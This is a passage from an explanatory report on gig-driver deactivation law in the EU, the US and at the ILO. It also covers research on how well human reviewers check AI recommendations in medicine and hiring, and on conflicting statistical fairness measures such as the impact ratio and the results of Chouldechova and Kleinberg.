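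The consultancy Oxera, commissioned by the foundation, estimated that 66.7% of the British drivers in its data and 48% of the Dutch ones now earned less per hour, with average losses of £5,337 and €7,508 a year. The Dutch figure is weak evidence of harm to drivers as a whole, because about half would have earned less even if earnings had only varied at random. The British figure is harder to explain by chance.

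### Flexible hours and fraud control

Drivers choose their own hours, which gives platforms a serious argument for treating them as self-employed. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Keith Chen, a former head of economic research at Uber, and his colleagues used the times drivers chose to work to estimate the lowest pay they would have accepted for each hour. They concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. For example, a father who drives for an hour after his children are asleep could not easily replace that with an evening shift.

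An employer that has to pay for waiting time has a reason to limit how many drivers can log in. Regular drivers might then wait less and earn more, while occasional drivers might be unable to log in. This may help explain why some Dutch drivers sided with Uber. But a platform can let drivers choose their hours and still give them reasons and a fair hearing before it deactivates their accounts, so flexibility is a much better argument against employee status than against these protections.

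Fraud and safety are better arguments for acting quickly. Some drivers fake trips or let other people use their accounts, and a platform that learns of an alleged assault should not let the driver keep working while it investigates. These risks justify a temporary suspension, but they are a weaker reason for a permanent one, because by then the platform has had time to ask the driver what happened.

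Even accurate software can flag many honest people. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 drivers cheat, and that the software catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 cheats and 990 honest drivers. If a platform closed all 1,890 accounts, more than half would belong to honest drivers, even though the software had judged about 99% of all drivers correctly.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

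Directive 2024/2831 would give a driver several of the rights that the Amsterdam drivers had to sue for. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

A platform must tell drivers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data and main criteria those systems use, and how important each criterion is. It must also state its grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Drivers should get this information by their first working day and again before significant changes.

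A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a driver's account. The platform must give the driver written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must give a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the driver. Software may still assign trips and set pay without a person approving each decision, but the driver can ask for an explanation.

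The directive also covers employment status. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the driver is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. In a case like the one in Amsterdam, Uber would then have to show that an individual driver was an entrepreneur. But each country's law largely determines which facts indicate control, so drivers who use the same app in different countries could still be classified differently.

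Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds Lithuania. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, also counts four, and reports that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protection.

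A driver in one of the other 23 countries generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until his country has adopted it, although judges should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), and the Commission can take them to court. Until his country complies, the driver has to rely on the GDPR, including Article 22, which the EU is currently rewriting.

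### Deactivation laws in the United States

No US federal law gives ride drivers a general right to challenge a deactivation, so their protection depends on where they work. California's Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, treats drivers as independent contractors if platforms meet certain conditions. It requires a platform to state in its contract the grounds for dismissing a driver and to offer an appeal.

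Colorado and Minnesota passed laws in 2024 that require platforms to have written deactivation policies and to reconsider deactivations when drivers ask. Binns and colleagues note that Colorado's law also requires platforms to tell drivers a trip's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. Washington State's 2022 law lets drivers get help with their appeals from a drivers' centre outside the platform.

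Seattle has stricter rules, in force since January 2025. A platform must normally give a worker 14 days' notice of deactivation, have a person review the decision, and hand over the records it relied on. Its reasons must relate to running the service safely and efficiently. Uber and the grocery platform Instacart sued, but a federal judge refused to block the rules. The rules protect people who deliver meals and groceries, including Uber's couriers, but not ride drivers, who come under the state law instead.

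In California, drivers appeal to the same company that closed their account, while in Seattle the city government can itself investigate and penalise platforms. A drivers' centre offers a level of protection between these two, because an experienced representative can press for evidence that a driver alone would not know to request.

### The ILO's convention

The first international treaty on platform work also deals with deactivation. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments negotiate with employers and unions, adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to the trade union body ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026). Bot Populi reports that the US and New Zealand governments voted against it and that fourteen other governments abstained, including the UK, India and Japan.

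The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries that ratify it to make platforms tell people, before they start work, how automated systems monitor them and affect their access to work. People can ask for a written explanation if a system makes a significant decision that harms their access to work. They can also ask for a review if a platform withholds money or closes their account.

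The treaty is weaker than the EU directive in several places. It calls for review "as appropriate" and "appropriate human involvement", but does not require that a person make the decision to close an account. What someone can demand may also depend on their employment status. The treaty requires countries to classify workers correctly according to the facts, without presuming that they are employees. eTrade for all notes that the treaty prohibits neither self-employment nor any particular business model.

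*Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), an early legal analysis, concedes that the treaty contains significant compromises but considers it a binding foundation for national laws and litigation. However, a government could write a law that satisfied the treaty and still let platforms keep most of their rules secret, because the treaty also directs countries to protect commercially sensitive information. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect twelve months after the second ratification, in June 2027 at the earliest.

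## What human oversight requires and how well it works

The EU's rules on closing drivers' accounts, California's on refusing care and Britain's on rejecting applicants by software alone all rely on human oversight, meaning arrangements by which people can understand, check, override or stop a system. The usual argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person reviews the software's output.
2. The reviewer can recognise a wrong output.
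3. The reviewer is free to reject it.
4. The reviewer therefore catches the software's errors.
5. Because a person took part in the decision, somebody is accountable for it.

Sometimes nobody really reviews the software's output. The Amsterdam judges suspected this of Uber's fraud team, and patients allege it of Cigna's doctors. An organisation can fix this by paying people to open the files. At four minutes each, 10,000 applications for a trainee scheme would take one person about 17 working weeks. It is harder to make sure that reviewers recognise errors and dare to reject them. Even then, the total number of errors may not fall, because reviewers also reject correct outputs.

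### When checking adds errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. She corrects 15 errors and misses 35, but she also overturns 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, which raises the total from 50 errors to 73.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones she overturns, and *f* the share of right ones she overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

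*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When 5% of the recommendations are wrong, *h* has to be more than 19 times *f* for the reviewer to reduce the number of errors. If she overturns 4% of the right ones, she needs to catch more than 76% of the wrong ones. If she catches only 30% of the wrong ones, she can overturn at most about 1.6% of the right ones. A reviewer who catches 30% and overturns 4% reduces errors only when more than about 12% of the recommendations are wrong, so software becomes harder for a reviewer to improve on as it gets more accurate.

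In effect, the condition requires more than half of her overrides to be correct, and in the example only 15 of 53 are. It also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. A hospital might accept 38 needless scans to catch 15 missed bleeds. A reviewer who can only turn refusals into approvals can't wrongly refuse anyone.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a summary of psychological research, reports that people struggle to tell accurate AI outputs from inaccurate ones, and that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians who could consult a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. Some physicians may have asked it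 poor questions, but others probably rejected good advice.

### Whether reviewers recognise wrong advice

Reviewers can also show automation bias, trusting the software over their own evidence. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82% and 46%.

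Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at the same 20 scans with and without AI. For scans where the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

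Training people to use AI does not seem to be enough to ensure that they catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Since only half of their cases had flawed recommendations, the drop in their scores on those cases was probably about twice the gap between the two averages.

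These results from Pakistan and those of Dratsch and colleagues somewhat overstate automation bias. Both compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap arises because right advice helps people. To find out whether wrong advice makes people abandon a correct judgment, researchers need to know what those people thought before they saw the advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer.

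Sources seem to have made wrong advice more persuasive. When physicians thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. But the sources may not have caused all of the difference, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to think its sources support it.

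The study's results are good for patients on average, but they cast doubt on whether the physicians were checking the model. The published figures imply that the model was right on 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians each assessed, or 87.5%. The physicians would probably have been slightly more accurate if they had copied its answers instead of reviewing them.

The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no help, and others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the unaided group. When both the model's diagnosis and its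 explanation were wrong, radiologists with the list adopted its first suggestion 80% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other two groups given advice.

This casts some doubt on the FDA's former view that software should offer clinicians several options. The list may have given its first item more authority, although one would expect a list to make clinicians think. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4's first choice was wrong more often in the list format.

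Explanations don't always help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations accompanied them. A highlighted area on a scan shows what influenced the software, whereas a radiologist can check the claims in written reasoning against what she knows.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

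A recruiter reviewing a shortlist faces a different problem, because discrimination may not show in any single recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so that the researchers could discard answers from people who weren't paying attention.

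Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that favoured neither group, favoured one group moderately or favoured it completely. The moderate bias copied what the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed it. After exclusions, they had 1,526 scenarios to analyse. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
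|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Completely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it slightly when it was extreme. Even those who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for these jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

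The participants came from an online panel and weren't professional recruiters, although the researchers found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. The four serious candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and participants could defend each choice on its merits. But employers often choose between similar candidates, and a small preference repeated in thousands of ties can exclude many people. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time may be unable to notice the pattern.

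In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned them that relying on the one that used gender and nationality might lead them to discriminate.

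The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, and the discriminatory model led them to favour men instead. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. In terms of the break-even condition, the professionals overrode many recommendations, but no more often when the model was discriminatory.

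### Whether reviewers are free to disagree

In follow-up interviews with 13 of these professionals, participants said their job was to represent their employer, and they were not willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

Some organisations openly discourage staff from overriding automated decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules for doing so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they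 feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from people on benefits, staff were supposed to check debt notices but had targets for how many they issued.

Reviewers can be under pressure to confirm a system's flags even without a ban or a target. A reviewer who rejects a fraud flag can be blamed if the driver turns out to have cheated. If she confirms a flag against an honest driver, she has followed the system, and the driver may never find anyone to complain to. A reviewer who wants to keep her job will confirm doubtful flags unless her employer investigates both kinds of mistake.

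### Five conditions, and Article 14

To recognise an error, a reviewer needs information about the case and the system, the competence to judge it, and enough time. To correct the error, she needs authority to change the result and confidence that her employer won't punish her for disagreeing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers some of these requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for recruiting and managing workers. It will apply to such software from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

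| Condition | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer can understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output |
| Competence | The system's design helps her monitor it and notice faults |
| Time | Nothing specific |
| Authority | She can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Nothing specific |

Article 14 mainly sets design requirements for developers, which explains some of its omissions. A developer can add an override button but can't decide how many files an employer gives each recruiter. A separate article requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time and protection from reprisals, but an employer could read it as only technical help. The Platform Work Directive is clearer, requiring platforms to provide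 enough staff for oversight and protecting those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing the job.

Article 14 also includes little about what information the human overseer should have on the affected person. A recruiter might understand the ranking software perfectly but see only the score and the CV it was based on. She could, in a sense, check the calculation, but she would have no independent evidence to test the score against.

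Under Article 14, the system should enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice contained errors, so awareness is a weak safeguard. The same article has a stronger safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as a face match. At least two competent people must normally verify the identification separately before a deployer acts on it. Article 14 does not require this for a rejected applicant or a patient.

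It may also be hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proof requires knowing what the right outcome would have been. In hiring, a reviewer who has to protect applicants' rights must consider EU discrimination law rather than simply apply the developer's statistical definition of fairness. That law depends heavily on context, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same shortlist.

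It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable for accepting a bad recommendation if she had the information, competence, time and freedom to reject it. If she lacked them, she had little control over the decision, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. The EDPS suggests that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone. The employer, hospital or platform would then have to answer for the decision, because it chose the software and the reviewers' working conditions.

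### Losing the skill to check

Competent reviewers may lose their competence over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that engineers install a system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that the skills needed to check an AI's work can fade within months. It covered four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The centres continued to do some examinations without it. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous procedures, carried out the unassisted examinations. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced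 and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors might have come to depend on the software and searched less carefully without it. But the researchers did not assign the centres to adopt AI at random, and something else may have changed, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. One reason to suspect this is that the detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, according to Healthcare in Europe, which is also lower than the rate before AI. That difference is small enough to be chance, but if AI helps doctors find adenomas, one would expect a rise.

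Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, points out that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. They compared examinations with and without AI by doctors who used it regularly, and regular use may have made those doctors worse at unassisted examinations. According to The Decoder, experts want hospitals to monitor doctors' performance and have them practise regularly without the software. This would be slightly less efficient, but otherwise a hospital might not learn that its doctors can't manage alone until the software fails.

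### Where reviewers and software do well together

The best evidence for human oversight comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

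*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, so AI-supported screening found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard screening. That difference may be due to chance, but the researchers aimed to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse. It also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's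 *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

These results are consistent with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because wrong advice can badly mislead a radiologist in a particular case while good advice helps many more patients. MASAI also used software to decide where a second reading would be most useful, and a radiologist still read every image. But no group in the trial used software alone, so we can't determine how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. The trial shows that radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it, which is the comparison a screening service needs when choosing between them.

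Reviewers can also do well when they know something the software doesn't. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating before anyone has entered it in the record. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The personnel and banking staff whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also thought they were better at assessing an applicant's particular situation. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers deliberately gave the models and the participants the same facts about each applicant. The staff may be right, but personal bias can also enter a decision through an impression that an applicant would "fit in".

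Fraud flags are a particularly good use of a reviewer's time. In the earlier example of 100,000 drivers, more than half of the flags were wrong, so even a reviewer who cleared drivers at random would slightly reduce the number of errors. One who asked drivers about their cancelled trips and looked at their evidence should do much better. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations that are 95% correct, with no new information, is much less likely to help.

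### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies expect people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this reliably.
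3. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can point to the person who was supposed to prevent it.
5. An agency should therefore have to justify using the algorithm, and show that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts either. The public should be able to review that case.

Green and Yiling Chen had earlier tested how people use risk scores when making decisions about defendants awaiting trial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in some conditions the scores widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

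Article 22 of the GDPR shows how the third step can happen. If an employer adds a reviewer with real influence, Article 22 no longer applies, even if the ranking software is as poor as before. The EDPS likewise warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect reviewers to find the defects. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The developers relied on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time or knowledge to challenge its recommendations.

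Green objects to assuming that a reviewer will make a bad algorithm acceptable, but he doesn't propose leaving algorithms unsupervised. A weak check is better than none, because even a tired reviewer may notice that the software has rejected every applicant from one university or recommended chemotherapy for a patient without cancer.

MASAI is a better reply to his second step, because it shows that people and software can work well together on a task with clear outcomes. It also supports his conclusion, since the researchers tested the whole arrangement before recommending it. Few employers could run a similar trial, but a large one could at least test its software and reviewers together on last year's applications before using them on this year's.

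People may also want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. A driver whose passengers really did fail to turn up may want to explain this to someone who can understand it. That is a good reason to let him speak to a person who can reopen his account, but it is not a good reason to believe that a reviewer who sees only his fraud score will protect him.

Green's remedy suits government better than business. Citizens can reasonably demand a say in how a benefits office uses software, but public bodies don't normally approve an employer's choice of ranking tool. His demand for evidence applies more easily to business. An employer that tells applicants a person checks every decision should know whether those checks improve the decisions.

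### Designing a better check

Having a reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the software's at least makes her look at the case. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which physicians diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also judged first, yet they still gave up right answers in more than a third of the cases where the model was wrong. Judging first also takes longer. Its main advantage may be the record it leaves, which a hospital can use to check how often the software changes its doctors' minds and whether those changes were justified.

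Another option is to tell reviewers which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians and six cases, three of which came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than the ones language models make themselves. If several models share a mistake, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

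Sampling can reveal errors that nobody would otherwise see. An employer could take a sample of 100 applications that the software graded red, hide the grades and have experienced recruiters read them carefully. If the recruiters find eight suitable people, then probably between 4 and 15 in every 100 red-graded applicants are suitable. The review directly helps only those eight, but the employer can use the result to decide whether to change the threshold or have someone read the rest of the red-graded applications. The sample can also show whether the software makes a particular kind of mistake, such as marking applicants down for career breaks.

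Employers can also test reviewers by mixing fictional applications with real ones, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose a recruiter reviewing the fictional applications overturns 12 of 40 wrong recommendations and 8 of 200 correct ones. She has caught 30% of the errors and rejected 4% of the correct recommendations, the same rates as the reviewer who turned 50 errors into 73. If sampling shows that the software is wrong about 5% of the time, her overrides add more errors than they remove, and her employer should change how she reviews its recommendations, perhaps by letting her override them only when she has found new information. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, her overrides reduce the errors, but the employer should look for better software.

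## What fairness means in each setting

An employer that tests its software on last year's applications has to decide what counts as a fair result. It could compare the shares of men and women the software selects, the shares of suitable men and women it rejects, or the shares of recommended men and women who turn out to be suitable. These comparisons can give different answers, so whoever picks one partly decides whether the software looks fair.

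### Three measures of the same tool

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. The hiring software selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Selected | 50 | 20 |
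| Selected and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Selected but unqualified | 10 | 4 |
| Qualified but rejected | 10 | 4 |

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here it is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

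A tool has *equal predictive value* if the people it selects are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from. This tool does, since 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. Recruiters have good reason to care about this, because if the rates differed, they would learn to trust the tool's recommendations less for one group.

*Equal error rates* means that the tool makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. This tool misses 20% of the qualified people in each group. But it selects 10 of the 50 unqualified people in group A, a false-positive rate of 20%, and 4 of the 80 in group B, a rate of 5%. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, and unqualified people in group A are four times as likely to benefit this way.

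The employer can improve one of these results only by making another worse, unless it finds a more accurate tool. To raise the impact ratio to 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, it would have to select 40 people from group B, of whom at most half could be qualified. To give unqualified people in group B the same 20% chance of selection as those in group A, it would have to select 16 of them as well as the 16 qualified ones. Only half of those selected from group B would then be qualified, and the impact ratio would still be only 0.64.

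A qualified applicant has the same chance in either group, so the ratio of 0.4 may be less alarming than it looks, depending on what the employer means by "qualified". If, like Duke Power, the employer counts only people with a diploma that the job doesn't require, the figure of 20 for group B is a poor measure of how many in that group could do the work.

In hiring, the impact ratio is easier to calculate than the other two measures because it requires only the applicants' groups and results. The other two require knowing who is qualified, and an employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done. But the impact ratio can be close to 1 even when failure rates differ greatly. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a kill question, the ratio is 0.92, although women fail five times as often as men.

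Federal agencies chose the impact ratio, and an employer has to justify its hiring tool when the ratio is low. Developers and employers can largely decide under the law whether to check the other two measures, and an applicant seldom learns which measure the developer or employer used.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links these quantities. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, PPV the share of selected people who are qualified, FNR the share of qualified people the tool misses, and FPR the share of unqualified people it selects. Then

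FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The qualified people the tool selects make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, where *p* is the share of the group who are qualified. For each of them, the tool also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which at a PPV of 80% is one for every four. Dividing the share of the group who are unqualified but selected by the share who are unqualified, 1 − *p*, gives a false-positive rate of *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates have to differ.

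Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both claims were correct, and in the data 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if predictive value and miss rates are equal for both groups, the equation gives a false-positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants.

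ProPublica's measure matters to a defendant who would not have reoffended, because a false positive in court can mean jail, while Northpointe's matters to a judge who has to decide what a high score means. Each organization chose the measure that supported its case, and they could not have settled by calculation which measure to prefer.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of people who score 0.7 are qualified. They also wanted qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people likewise. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) gives a short proof that this is impossible unless both groups have the same share of qualified people or the software never makes a mistake. Calibrated scores add up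 to the number of qualified people, which is 50 in group A of the example. If qualified people average 0.8 in both groups, they account for 40 of the 50 points in group A, which leaves 10 for the 50 unqualified people, an average of 0.2. In group B the scores add up to 20 and qualified people account for 16, which leaves 4 points for 80 unqualified people, an average of 0.05.

Outside the special cases, no developer, however clever, can satisfy all the fairness conditions exactly. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that an impossibility theorem does not mean "very difficult" or "rarely possible". People sometimes conclude from such theorems that fairness is impossible, which *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) calls a misinterpretation.

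*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that many models can meet seemingly incompatible fairness measures if small differences are acceptable. In the example, if 45 people in group B were qualified instead of 20, the false-positive rates would be 20% and about 16%, and the impact ratio would be 0.9. An employer could reasonably accept these differences. When the groups differ a lot, the conflict is serious and somebody has to choose between the measures.

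Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove more generally that no finite list of such comparisons can certify that a tool is fair. One can picture the difference between two groups' data as an arrow. Each comparison checks one direction, so with any finite list the arrow may point in a direction nobody has checked. The proof counts every difference between groups as possible unfairness, including harmless ones such as which sports people mention on their CVs, so it shouldn't worry an employer much. But it is a good reason to doubt a developer that calls its product fair because of three reassuring figures.

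The theorems also don't show that anyone has to accept the figures of 50 and 20. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* notes that a decision-maker controls only its own predictions, not the data about people or the outcomes. This is true of a recruiter with a finished tool, but less true of the employer, which decides what "qualified" means, where to advertise, and whether to train people who narrowly miss. Ben Green, the critic of human-oversight policies, argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) for looking beyond the single decision to why the groups differ and what happens to the people who lose out.

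*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that people who pick a fairness measure should state the values behind it. For example, an employer could say in a sentence or two that it accepts a low impact ratio because it wants every qualified applicant to have the same chance, and explain how it knows who is qualified. An applicant could then challenge either the reason or the explanation.

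### When cost stands in for need

In medicine, too, the reliability of a fairness measure depends on how accurately the records show who was ill. The best-known case is described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. It examined software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%.

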